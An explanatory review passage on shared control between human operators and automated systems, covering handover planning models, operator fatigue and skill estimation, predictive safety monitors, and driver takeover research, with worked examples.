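Wray and colleagues tested the vehicle model on OpenStreetMap road data for parts of ten American cities. They assumed that people would prefer the car to drive itself on roads with a speed limit of 30 or more. For each city they ran 100 trials, comparing a driver alone, a car alone, and a driver and car that could exchange control. Times are averages in seconds, and a dash means the car could not reach the destination.

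| City | Driver alone | Car alone | Driver and car | Share of time the car drove itself where it could, with a driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 128 | – | 128 | 13% |
| Baltimore | 146 | 232 | 154 | 46% |
| Boston | 136 | – | 140 | 95% |
| Chicago | 99 | – | 142 | 85% |
| Denver | 128 | – | 132 | 81% |
| Los Angeles | 120 | – | 120 | 42% |
| New York City | 294 | – | 313 | 54% |
| Pittsburgh | 81 | – | 89 | 8% |
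| San Francisco | 151 | 183 | 174 | 80% |
| Seattle | 111 | 138 | 111 | 0% |

The car alone reached its destination in three of the ten cities, and the driver and car together reached it in all ten. Sharing control took about 150 seconds on average across the cities, compared with 139 for the driver alone. The amount of automated driving varied widely. In Boston the car did nearly all the driving it could, which took 4 extra seconds, while in Seattle the driver did all the driving.

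The longer times are puzzling because the model's cost function counts only travel time and uses the preference for automated driving to break ties. An optimal plan should therefore never be slower on average than leaving the driver in control throughout, yet in Chicago it was slower by 43 seconds. Perhaps the preference affected the plans more in the experiment than the cost function suggests. The table shows that a car limited to some roads can reach many more places with a person's help, but it cannot show that sharing control saves time compared with an ordinary driver.

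The routes were also short, taking about one and a half to five minutes, and the drivers were simulated. The results depend on the model's assumptions about people, which determined the probabilities of successful handovers. The researchers built a driving simulator from a real car and three projectors, in which a person could receive a request while reading, but they left experiments with people in a full-scale simulator for later work.

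### Trading success against the operator's effort

A list of live states can express "never let the car drive here". Some tasks need rules about the order of events, such as "collect the medicine before going to the ward, and always avoid the stairs". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It adds operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until") to ordinary logic, so the hospital rule becomes

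◇(medicine ∧ ◇ward) ∧ □¬stairs

Controller synthesis automatically constructs a policy from a rule of this kind. A program turns the rule into an automaton, which records how much of the rule the robot has satisfied so far. It then combines the automaton with an MDP of the robot and searches for a policy with a high probability of satisfying the whole rule.

Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, apply this method to systems with an operator. They use one MDP for the system under automatic control, one for the same system under the operator's control, and one for the operator's attention. The third is similar to the attention model of Mouaddib and colleagues. The planner's two objectives are to satisfy the rule and to spare the operator effort.

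A simple example shows how these objectives conflict. A robot arm has to put one small and one large object into a box. It succeeds with the small object 85% of the time and with the large one 50% of the time, while an operator controlling the arm succeeds 95% and 75% of the time. Under the quickest policy, the robot requests the operator's attention immediately and the operator does as much as possible. The policy that requires the least human effort leaves everything to the robot, which will eventually succeed because it can try again after dropping something.

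Fu and Topcu then gave speed a weight of 0.8 and effort a weight of 0.2. Under the resulting policy, the operator still handles the large object. If only the small object remains and the operator is attentive, the operator tries to pick it up while the robot signals that the operator can pay less attention. If the attempt fails and the operator's attention has dropped, the robot finishes the job.

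Such a policy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy improves one objective without making the other worse. To find it, the program calculates the best value each objective could reach on its own, then minimises the largest weighted shortfall from these two values. Adding the weighted objectives instead would miss some efficient policies.

In a larger example, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid of pavement, grass, gravel and sand. It must visit one region and then another, or keep returning to a third, while avoiding obstacles. The robot reaches the intended square 95% of the time on pavement, whether or not the operator is in control, but on sand it does so 65% of the time by itself and 80% with the operator. If a route leads past an obstacle on sand, even the operator may hit it, so a system like this may have no strong policy. Knowing that a policy is weak would not help the planner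 choose a route, but the temporal-logic method can still compare policies by how likely they are to satisfy the task's requirements.

But the method treats avoiding obstacles and visiting regions as parts of one rule, so a user who gives more weight to sparing the operator may get a policy that is more likely to hit an obstacle. Safety-first planning forbids this trade. A designer could prevent it by ranking obstacle avoidance first and applying the weights only to the remaining objectives. The success measure also gives less credit for later success. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Fu and Topcu use for the robot arm, certain success after 50 steps counts as only 0.36, so the measure is not a plain probability of success.

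Fu and Topcu assume that all three models are given, although in practice a designer might have to learn them from experiments. They point out that a bored or tired operator may perform worse, but in their model attention affects only whether the operator can take control, not the operator's success rates.

### Predicting which situations will need a person

The capability function in the vehicle model is a fixed list, which works for roads that a map can label in advance, but a lorry with an unsecured load can make any road difficult. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes an architecture that assesses the situation itself.

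The car's usual driving software makes the decisions, and a planner simulates where they will lead. A second component checks the predicted states against an ontology, a formal description of road situations and how they relate. It looks for dangerous patterns and rates how critical the route is by their number and severity. If the rating is too high, the planner searches for an alternative, such as a different lane, which sometimes makes the handover unnecessary. If no alternative exists, the car can ask the driver to take over earlier than a system that reacts only when the danger is present, and a language component turns the formal description into an explanation.

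This could supply the list ψ, which the two-controller model takes as given. But the architecture has no counterpart to ρ. It predicts when the car will need the driver but not how likely the driver is to respond, and Wiehr and colleagues prove no guarantee about the outcome. They implemented the framework with a driving simulator and proposed a study comparing a plain beep with an earlier request, a later explanation, or both, but they report no results from drivers.

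### Checking safety while the machine is running

A guarantee proved before the journey holds only if the world behaves as the model assumes. A runtime monitor checks for danger during operation, and a predictive monitor does so by forecasting the next few seconds or minutes.

In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to forecast the combined behaviour of a person and a machine. They run the network 30 times, randomly leaving out some of its connections each time, and use the spread of the predictions to estimate a range for each future moment. A monitor then compares the range with a rule written in temporal logic.

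Their main example is an automatic insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The pump cannot control what they eat. Suppose blood glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL. If the predicted range at one moment is 60 to 80, subtracting 70 gives a margin of −10 to +10, so the rule may or may not hold. If the range later falls to 40 to 65, the margin is −30 to −5. For a rule that must always hold, the monitor takes the smallest lower limit and the smallest upper limit over the whole period, which gives −30 to −5. Both are negative, so the rule fails even in the best predicted case.

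The size of the margin allows a graded response. The pump reduces its background insulin to 80% of the normal dose if the worst case is slightly below the limit, and to zero if it is more than 20 below. An alarm with only two settings would not distinguish these cases.

In simulations of adult patients, the monitor warned of hazards an average of 23 minutes ahead, compared with about one minute for a monitor that used only the average prediction. The adjusted pump also increased the time adults spent in the safe range from 90.9% to 96.3%. For adolescents, warnings also came earlier, but the monitor was less accurate overall than the simpler one. The number of hazards did not fall by a statistically significant amount for adolescents or children, though children spent more time in the safe range.

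Dong and colleagues also simulated cars following another vehicle on a straight road, with a rule against sharp braking and acceleration. The average number of violations fell from 4.88 to 0.51 for cautious drivers and from 4.18 to 0.52 for aggressive drivers. The cars kept a greater distance and drove only slightly more slowly. The warnings came on average 1.5 to 1.7 seconds in advance. That is enough time for software to brake more gently, but it would be far too little for a driver who is watching a film to take over.

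All the patients and drivers were simulated. The paper's theorem guarantees only that if the lower limit of the margin is positive, every value in the predicted range satisfies the rule. A real person may do something outside that range, and the monitor would then be wrong even though its calculation was correct.

A machine can also use a method called shielding, in which a program removes actions that could break a safety rule before the planner chooses among the rest. Feng argues that, in a car, such constraints have to hold throughout an exchange with the driver, including the time before an answer arrives. Suppose the car is travelling at 110 km/h, is 300 metres from roadworks it cannot handle, and asks the driver to take over. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 156 metres to stop, so it has to start braking in less than five seconds. At that point, a shield would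 remove the option of maintaining speed, even if the dialogue program was still waiting for an answer. The two-controller model's abort at the last time step has the same purpose, but it doesn't account for braking distance.

Another kind of monitor watches the driver after the handover, which the two-controller model already counts as a success. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that predicts how well a driver will steer, accelerate and brake in the first few seconds. It uses a simulated driver who misjudges distances, responds strongly to objects approaching fast, and acts after a delay. As the real driver moves the controls, the program adjusts the size of these three effects to match the driver's behavior. It can then simulate the next moments and warn the car's safety system if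 the driver is likely to do something dangerous.

In a study with 41 participants that connected a real vehicle to a simulation, this model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that did not adapt to the driver. Its estimates also correlated with measurements of the participants' eye movements, which is some evidence that it was tracking their perception of risk. The safety system would still have to decide when to correct the driver's steering or braking. A correction takes some control from a driver who has not offered it, and the two-controller model also gives that change zero probability.

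## Estimating how well the operator will perform

In the two-controller model, the driver can act at every junction, even when nearly asleep. The model specifies where the car must not drive itself, but not whether the driver or the car would do better on a road that both can handle. To compare them, the planner needs an estimate of the driver's skill.

The crudest estimate is that the operator never fails. Planners often assume this, according to *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a drone must photograph four places and repeats each photo until it gets a good one. If the autopilot takes a good photo 60% of the time and a tired operator 30%, the autopilot needs an average of 1.7 attempts per place and the operator 3.3. A planner that assumes a perfect operator would still assign every photo to the operator.

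### Measuring a fixed error rate

A planner can do better by giving the operator separate probabilities of success, as Fu and Topcu do for their robot arm. But a success rate measured under one workload may be wrong under another. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants used a decision tree to classify cases as hostile or not, with 120 seconds for each batch. Their hit and false-alarm rates roughly matched a simple model in which a person spends 12 seconds on each case, finishes ten, and answers the rest at random.

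If people are right 90% of the time on the cases they finish, this rule gives an average of 90% for a batch of ten but only 70% for a batch of 20. A planner that uses the rule can limit how many cases it refers to a person. Because the participants could rest between rounds, the rates apply only to rested people.

### Fatigue after a set number of tasks

Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, add fatigue by counting tasks. Their operator steers the camera of a surveillance drone. If k is the number of camera tasks so far, the probability of a good image is

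p(k) = p(0), if k < T

p(k) = f · p(0), if k ≥ T

T is the number of tasks after which fatigue sets in, and f is the fraction of the original accuracy that then remains. The starting accuracy p(0) is higher under a low workload than under a high one, and the two workload levels are equally likely. In one setting, p(0) is 0.9 under a low workload and 0.8 under a high one, with T = 10 and f = 0.7, so after ten tasks the operator's accuracy drops to 0.63 or 0.56 respectively. The planner can count tasks exactly, so it can determine when the operator is tired and use ordinary MDP algorithms.

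Research on vigilance gives some support for this shape. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of their initial value. However, they had no data from real drone operators and describe the numbers in their experiments as fictional. In their results, the operator's choice of roads had the largest effect on the trade-off between mission time and danger, and fatigue seemed to matter less than the operator's starting accuracy. This ranking is weak evidence about real operators because it rests on invented numbers.

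The planner also applies the same task count to every operator. An operator who slept badly may be tired after two tasks, but the planner will still classify them as fresh until the tenth.

### Random fatigue and a sensor

In Wray's model, the driver instead tires at random, with a probability of 0.1 per step. The driver has an even chance of being tired after about seven steps, but may tire after one or still be alert after 20. Since the planner cannot tell whether the driver is tired by counting steps, it relies on a noisy sensor.

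In Wray's model, a tired driver reaches the next junction as surely and as quickly as an alert one. Fatigue affects the plan through a second objective, which penalises the time a person spends driving while tired or on a road the car could handle. The planner ranks the two objectives as in safety-first planning, but puts travel time first and measures the slack as extra travel time.

Suppose the local roads take 10 minutes with the driver in control, and the motorway takes 13 with the car in control. With a slack of 5 minutes, the planner can send a tired driver by motorway. With no slack, it chooses the local roads for both tired and alert drivers. The designer has to decide how many minutes are worth adding to the trip to keep a tired person from driving, because the model leaves out accidents and so the planner can't work this out.

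Hidden fatigue also makes the plan take longer to compute. On a graphics processor, Wray's program took about six times as long to plan for Boston with a noisy sensor as with a perfect one, even though the noisy version used a somewhat smaller map.

*Human–Machine Shared Control for Path Following Considering Driver Fatigue Characteristics* describes a system in which fatigue changes how the driver steers. The system estimates fatigue from the driver's facial features and uses that estimate to divide control between driver and car.

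### Inferring skill from results

Costen and colleagues' planner infers the operator's condition from what happens while the operator is in control, so it doesn't need a sensor to monitor them. The model has four parts.

- The environment has a visible state s. For the drone, this is its position and the places it has already photographed well.
- Each operator has a set of performance profiles, such as "alert" and "tired". At any moment the operator is in one profile, χ, which the planner cannot see.
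- Each profile has its own transition function, T_χ(s, s′), which gives the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ when an operator with that profile is in control.
- The profile itself can change. While the operator is active, it changes from χ to χ′ with probability P(χ′ | s, χ). While the operator is idle, it does so with probability D(χ, χ′).

The autopilot counts as an operator too, usually with a single profile. The planner's only decision at each step is who should be in control. If it chooses operator i, the probability of the next combined state is

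T_χᵢ(s, s′) · P(χᵢ′ | s, χᵢ) · Πₖ≠ᵢ Dₖ(χₖ, χₖ′)

The first two factors describe what operator i achieves and how the work affects them. The last describes how every idle operator changes in the meantime. Separate functions for active and idle operators let a designer represent someone who tires while working and recovers while resting.

Costen and colleagues call this a mixed-observability MDP, meaning a POMDP in which the planner can see part of the state. The belief b only has to cover the operators' profiles. For one human operator, Bayes' rule gives two updates. If the human was in control and the environment moved from s to s′, then

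b′(χ′) ∝ Σ_χ b(χ) T_χ(s, s′) P(χ′ | s, χ)

where ∝ means that the planner scales the results to add up to 1. If the human was idle, the outcome carries no information about them, and

b′(χ′) = Σ_χ b(χ) D(χ, χ′)

In this model, whoever the planner chooses takes control immediately, so it has no equivalent of ρ, the two-controller model's probability that a handover works. Wray and colleagues' model includes ρ but assumes the driver is perfect once in control. A planner for a real car would need both ρ and an estimate of how well the driver performs, because a skilled driver may still be inattentive at the moment of transfer.

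### The drone operator, photo by photo

Costen and colleagues adapt the drone problem from *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2016), the journal version of Feng and colleagues' work. An alert operator takes a good photo with probability 0.9, a tired one with probability 0.3, and the autopilot with probability 0.6. If b is the planner's belief that the operator is alert, the operator's chance of a good photo is

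0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b

This exceeds the autopilot's 0.6 when b is above 0.5, so a planner that looks only at the next photo should choose the operator above that point and the autopilot below it.

Suppose b is 0.8 and the operator takes a bad photo. An alert operator would do this 10% of the time and a tired one 70%, so the new belief is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36

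and control should switch to the autopilot. If the photo had been good, the belief would have risen to 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92.

A bad photo is stronger evidence of fatigue than a report from Wray's sensor. Starting from the same belief of 0.8 that the operator is not fatigued, a report of fatigue that is right 75% of the time would lower the belief only to 0.57, and the operator would keep control. But a sensor can check the operator before they start work, while a planner that learns from results has to let the operator fail first. That does little harm when the failure is a blurred photo, but it is dangerous when a car leaves its lane. A designer could combine the two kinds of evidence, since Bayes' rule works the same way for both.

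### What looking one step ahead leaves out

The figures of 0.36 and 0.92 leave out the chance that the operator became tired while taking the photo. Costen and colleagues set this chance at 1 − (1/2)^(1/n), where n is the number of tasks after which an operator who started alert has a 50% chance of being tired. With n = 7, the chance is about 9% per task. Including it lowers the belief from 0.92 to 0.84 after a good photo and from 0.36 to 0.33 after a bad one.

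This small correction accounts for possible changes in the operator, so the planner can respond much sooner when one occurs after a long run of successes. Without it, ten good photos in a row would raise the belief so high that it would take seven consecutive bad ones to bring it below 0.5. With the correction, the belief never settles above about 0.86, however long the run, and one bad photo then lowers it to 0.42.

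A planner that looks only one step ahead also ignores the value of learning about the operator. In the drone example, a tired operator never recovers, and the belief b stays the same while the autopilot is in control. Once b falls below 0.5, a planner that considers only the next photo will never try the operator again, even though they may still be alert.

Suppose b is 0.45 and the drone has two equally valuable photos left to take. Using the autopilot for both gives 1.2 good photos on average. The operator has only a 0.57 chance of getting the first one right, but a good result would justify letting them take the second too, and after a bad one the planner can switch to the autopilot. This gives about 1.22 good photos on average, even allowing for fatigue. The operator is therefore the better choice for the first photo, although the autopilot is more likely to get it right.

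The full model accounts for both effects, because it plans over future beliefs as well as future photos. If some later photos were much harder for the autopilot, it could also save the operator for those.

### Two tests with simulated people

Costen and colleagues first compared three policies in the drone problem, averaging petrol use over 2,000 simulated runs. Each repeated photo uses 20 units of petrol and each flight between points on the map uses 60. The first policy came from their own model, solved approximately by sampling possible futures. The second, based on Feng and colleagues' assumptions, treated the operator as tired after a fixed number of tasks. The third used the correct random rate of fatigue but did not use the photos. It instead drew the operator's condition at random from the model.

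With the correct fatigue rate, the policy that learned from the photos used the least petrol. All three policies averaged between roughly 520 and 545 units, so the saving was at most about 5%. But most of the petrol went on flying, which the choice of operator hardly affects. The autopilot alone would use about 53 units on repeated photos and an operator who never tired would use about 9, so even an ideal operator could save only about 44 units.

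The second comparison tested what happens when the planner has the wrong fatigue rate. The planner used n = 7, while the true value ranged from 1 to 13. When operators tired sooner than expected, the policy with a fixed count used much more petrol, because it kept giving control to people who were already tired. The policy that learned from the photos detected the failures and switched to the autopilot, so its petrol use stayed close to that of a policy with the correct rate.

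The fixed count did much less harm when operators tired later than expected, which means overestimating their stamina is worse than underestimating it in this task. An alert operator needs only four or five photos on average for the whole mission, so the drone has often finished before the count reaches seven.

The other experiment used the computer game Angry Birds, in which players catapult birds at pigs hidden in a structure. Each game had five birds and six pigs, and before every shot the planner chose between an autonomous player and a "human", which was also software. In some games the "human" was a strong program that had won an Angry Birds competition for AI, and in the rest a weak one that chose a pig at random and ignored obstacles. The planner was not told which program was playing the human.

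Costen and colleagues built the profiles from 150 recorded games by each player. The rival policy used an MDP with a single human model, which blended results from the strong and weak programs. Blending can hide differences between operators that the planner needs to account for. In the drone example, blending equal numbers of alert and tired operators gives a success rate of 0.6, the same as the autopilot's, and this estimate would stay the same however many bad photos the operator took.

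The policy that updated its belief and the one that used a blended model did about equally well when nearly all the games had the same kind of human. When the human was strong in 25%, 50% or 75% of games, the policy that updated its belief hit more pigs. It also did better when both policies were set to a 50% share of strong players and the true share was anywhere from 0 to 100%. Costen and colleagues found no significant difference between starting from 50% and starting from the true share, which suggests that a few shots were enough to correct a poor starting belief.

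### When the operator fits none of the profiles

In these tests, the planner had the wrong fatigue rate or the wrong share of strong players, but always the right profiles. Costen and colleagues explicitly assume that each profile accurately represents the operator's behaviour. No person took part in either experiment, so the tests could not show how often real people fit the profiles.

Suppose an operator takes a good photo 65% of the time, slightly more often than the autopilot, and never tires. The planner's model has only two states for the operator: "alert", with good photos 90% of the time, and "tired", with good photos 30% of the time. If the planner starts with a probability of 0.8 that the operator is alert, the first bad photo lowers it to about 0.36, and a planner that looks one step ahead gives the rest of the mission to the autopilot. More evidence doesn't fix this, because it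 only shifts probability between two descriptions that are both wrong.

The planner could instead treat the success rate as an unknown number θ between 0 and 1. *Planning with Hidden Parameter Polynomial MDPs* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact way to do this when the transition probabilities are polynomials in the unknown numbers. If every value of θ is equally likely at first, each good photo multiplies the belief by θ and each bad one by 1 − θ. After three good photos and one bad, the belief is proportional to θ³(1 − θ), and the estimated success rate is two thirds. A planner with this estimate would keep the operator who is right 65% of the time.

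The method was tested on a standard benchmark and a simulated underwater glider whose response to ocean currents was uncertain, rather than on people. The method assumes that the unknown numbers stay fixed, which is reasonable for a glider's response to water but not for a person who is getting tired.

*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) shows how damaging it can be to assume that an operator won't change. In its simulations, a controller inferred how an operator weighed different cues and adapted accordingly. When the operator's weighting reversed after 60 seconds, the benefit of a controller that assumed no change fell from 0.92 to 0.06 on the study's measure. Allowing for a small drift in the model restored the benefit to between 0.91 and 0.96. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) likewise defines a partner by hidden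 parameters that may change during a task.

Another approach is to start without an operator model. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) proposes learning online when to hand over control, while using the person's demonstrations to improve the robot. This avoids wrong initial profiles, but the system has to gather its evidence during the work.

### Fitting models to real people

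Recent studies have begun to fit operator models to real people, though usually to one aspect of their behaviour at a time. The classification experiment measured how accuracy depends on workload. Sun and colleagues' driver model adjusts to an individual's driving just after a takeover. *MILE* (2025) models when people step in to correct a robot. In a study with ten participants and a real robot, it predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds of the same data. None of these models tracks how a person's skill changes over hours of work.

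Models of fatigue still rely heavily on simulation. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) studies a classifier that passes some cases to a human expert, whose accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then falls smoothly as the number of cases grows. This curve draws on psychological research and is more realistic than a sudden drop after a set number of tasks, but a program still simulates the expert's answers. The simulation also leaves out short-term recovery, so it cannot show whether a rest would be worth the delay.

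Even a model fitted to real behaviour can underestimate an operator's skill if the operator's aims differ from those it assumes. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) estimates how far an operator departs from the best possible control and adapts the robot's help to match. It assumes that the operator's task and intention are known and fixed. If a drone operator deliberately photographs a suspicious vehicle instead of the planned target, a planner with the same assumption would count the photo as a failure and raise its estimate of the probability that the operator is tired.

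People also improve with practice, which a model of fatigue alone cannot represent. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), 44 participants each completed three trials with a robotic hand, using a different method of sharing control in each. Learning produced larger differences between trials than the control methods did. Average completion times ranged from 249 to 280 seconds across the methods, but participants varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. A planner that estimated a new user's ability from the first trial could underestimate it in the third. Costen and colleagues' framework can represent this learning with a "novice" profile that may change to "skilled" while the operator is active, but the designer would need data from real users to set the probability of that change.

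## Handing control to a person who was not paying attention

A skilled and well-rested driver may still take over badly if they were watching a film when the car asked them to take control. The route planner represents this risk as the probability that a handover succeeds, and the examples so far have assumed a value for it. To estimate it, a designer needs to know how people behave when they resume control. A planner can also raise the probability by choosing what to tell the driver, and when.

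### Why automation leaves people less ready to act

Most driving automation on sale is what the standards body SAE calls Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must resume control on request. George, Suryana and colleagues describe Level 2 as a paradox in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), because drivers must stay constantly attentive while having much less to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem among industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

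A person who steers has to keep checking the lane and the cars ahead, and every correction shows them how the car is responding. Someone who only watches can look away for several seconds, usually without consequence. George and colleagues cite earlier research linking the shift from active control to passive monitoring with mental underload, lower vigilance and slower reactions. Drivers who only monitor also feel less strongly that they are causing the car's movements, which is associated with lower awareness and engagement.

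If the planner lets the car drive for 40 minutes on the motorway, it then hands control to someone who has had little to do in that time. There is only weak evidence for modelling this as a steady loss of engagement with time. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, varied how long the automation ran before it handed control to 40 people in a driving simulator. They found no significant effect of duration, although so small a study could easily miss one. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. The driver's activity while the car drives itself may be a better guide to engagement than the number of minutes.

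### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time is the time a driver needs to regain control, and the time budget is how long the car allows. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to find out what budget is enough. The 2025 preprint of their review gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, but the means of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they have been doing something else, especially if it is mentally demanding. SWOV's *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which summarises a meta-analysis of 129 studies, also notes that results vary widely.

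These figures are group averages, so they understate how long some individuals take. In the slowest study, at least one driver must have needed 19.79 seconds or more. Planning a handover requires an estimate of the share of drivers who will respond within the time budget, and the mean alone doesn't provide one. For example, if nine drivers in ten take 2 seconds and the tenth takes 9.2, the mean is 2.72 seconds, but one handover in ten fails with a budget of 5 seconds. The mean could be the same if every driver took between 2 and 4 seconds, in which case no handover would fail.

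It would help to know in advance which drivers will be slow to take over. *Highly automated driving*, a study of individual abilities, found that working memory mattered most for takeover success, followed by visuomanual coordination and driving experience. Drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, had a higher risk of collision. A car has no easy way to measure any of these. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* that prediction methods still do not adequately account for differences between individuals.

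Takeover time also varies with the car's equipment. In a meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, Sekadakis and Yannis associate alerts that request a takeover with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time. They associate head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with a 14.8% reduction.

Researchers disagree about how much warning to give drivers. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* describes earlier comparisons of 5- or 6-second warnings with 7- or 8-second ones, and uses 7 seconds in its own experiment. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that each additional second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time, so the margin grows by only 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that too long a warning can also make drivers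 less alert.

### How well people drive afterwards

Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration, forwards and sideways, and with more variation in lane position. This may be partly because urgent situations cause both a fast response and a rough manoeuvre. Even so, a planner that only minimises response time could choose alarms that startle people into swerving.

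Favaro and colleagues measured how far drivers drifted from the centre of their lane after the automation disengaged. The drivers had to stay in the lane but left it unintentionally in 69% of cases. All but one participant still described their takeover as successful. After taking control, 78% accelerated and steered rather than braking, and about a third of these people later remembered having braked. A designer who relied on drivers' own accounts to judge the quality of handovers would be badly misled.

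The average maximum drift rose from 3 feet at 55 mph to 6.5 feet at 65 mph, so a car could make a handover safer by slowing down before it signals the driver to take over. Drivers older than 55 did best, so the results don't support an upper age limit. Favaro and colleagues call their results preliminary because the sample was small.

Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests how often a takeover can go badly wrong. Their 41 participants sat in a real car body surrounded by projected traffic. In each trial, the car approached roadworks at 100 km/h and signalled them to take over 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds in advance. Until then, they had been watching the road, watching a video, reading a book or playing a phone game. They took control by pressing the brake, then had to slow down and move into the lane on the right.

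Each person did this 32 times, making 1,312 takeovers in total. Sun and colleagues later analysed 200 episodes that contained a collision, which they report were about 57.3% of all such episodes. That implies roughly 350 collisions, or about one in every four takeovers. The participants were university students and other young adults in deliberately difficult traffic, so we shouldn't expect this rate on real roads. But under the two-controller model, all of these takeovers would count as successes, because the driver ended up in control.

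Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. Public reports record thousands of crashes involving Level 2 systems in recent years, but a planner cannot turn that number into a probability without knowing how many takeovers went well. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many Level 2 takeovers on the road follow no request, so researchers cannot time the response from a request as they can in a simulator. The study instead measures how long before the automation's logged disengagement the driver first acted. This measure is useful for studying how people intervene, but it is not the response time that a handover planner needs.

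### What hands on the wheel can show

Cars commonly check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes are on the road. Sun and colleagues describe both as only weakly correlated with a safe takeover. A driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, or look at roadworks without having worked out which lane is open.

According to Feng, a driver whose eyes are on the road may not yet understand the situation, may not intend to step in, or may be unable to control the car. These parts of readiness develop at different rates after an interruption, so a driver may move the wheel or pedals before understanding what is happening. That first movement, like looking at the road, is therefore incomplete evidence of readiness.

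Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel can make hand position a weaker sign that they are ready to take over. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% probability that the driver is ready, and 90% of ready drivers hold the wheel. If only 30% of unready drivers hold it, seeing hands on the wheel raises the probability that the driver is ready to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. Now suppose the car sounds an alarm whenever the driver lets go, so that 85% of unready drivers hold the wheel. The same observation then raises the probability only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.425), or about 0.51. The rule may still be worth having, because drivers whose hands are already on the wheel can steer sooner.

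### The handover as a planning problem

The planner therefore has to persuade a driver whose condition it cannot see to take control within a limited time. In the POMDP that Wray and colleagues use for this, the state has four parts while the handover is under way:

- t, the number of seconds left;
- h, the driver's condition, such as "attentive" or "absorbed in a film";
- m, the last message the car gave;
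- n, the number of seconds since that message.

The three end states are success, abort and failure. The observations are readings from sensors such as a face or eye tracker. Each second, the car can give a message, stay silent, or give up and make a safe stop. A blinking light bothers people less than a continuous alarm but is less likely to get their attention.

Three probabilities describe the driver. P_c(h, m, n) is the chance that a driver in condition h takes control n seconds after message m. P_h(h, m, n, h′) is the chance that the driver's condition changes from h to h′. P_o(h, o) is the chance of sensor reading o when the driver is in condition h. The planner always knows t, m and n, so its belief has to cover only the driver's condition, and it starts by treating every condition as equally likely. If another second passes without a takeover and the sensor gives reading o, Bayes'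 rule gives

b′(h′) ∝ P_o(h′, o) Σₕ b(h) (1 − P_c(h, m, n)) P_h(h, m, n, h′)

Because of the factor 1 − P_c, the driver's lack of response counts as evidence. If an attentive driver would almost certainly have reacted to an alarm by now, the belief shifts towards "absorbed" even when the eye tracker provides no information.

The same structure works for handing control back to the car, and a designer can build separate versions for different settings, such as a bend on a motorway or a quiet suburban street. Wray solves the problem approximately by computing the best action for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them.

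However, the published rewards include no penalty for a safe stop at the last moment and no reward for success. A planner that followed them literally would stay silent, which incurs almost no penalty, and pull over at the end. To make asking the driver worthwhile, the designer has to penalize the stop itself, for example by counting the time the car will then spend waiting.

### Two messages in 20 seconds

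Suppose the car has 20 seconds left and each message takes 10 seconds, including the wait for a response. This is more time than the experiments allowed, but a car can start that early if its map shows where the motorway ends. A soft chime gets the driver to take over with probability 0.5, and a loud alarm with probability 0.7, but the alarm annoys the driver. If the attempts are independent, the chances of success are as follows.

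- Soft, then soft: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- Soft, then loud: 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85
- Loud, then loud: 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

Sounding the loud alarm before the soft chime would also give 0.85, but every driver would hear the alarm. If the car starts with the chime, half of the drivers respond to it and never hear the alarm, so it makes sense for messages to become more urgent.

Whether to use the alarm at all depends on how bad a failed handover is. Suppose a failure means waiting 20 minutes at the roadside, and hearing one alarm is as unpleasant as c extra minutes of travel. Two chimes then add an average of 0.25 × 20, or 5 minutes. A chime followed by an alarm adds the equivalent of 3 + 0.5c minutes, since half of the drivers hear the alarm. Two alarms add the equivalent of 1.8 + 1.3c minutes, since everyone hears the first and 30% hear the second. The planner should use two alarms if c is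 below 1.5, a chime and then an alarm if c is between 1.5 and 4, and two chimes if c is above 4.

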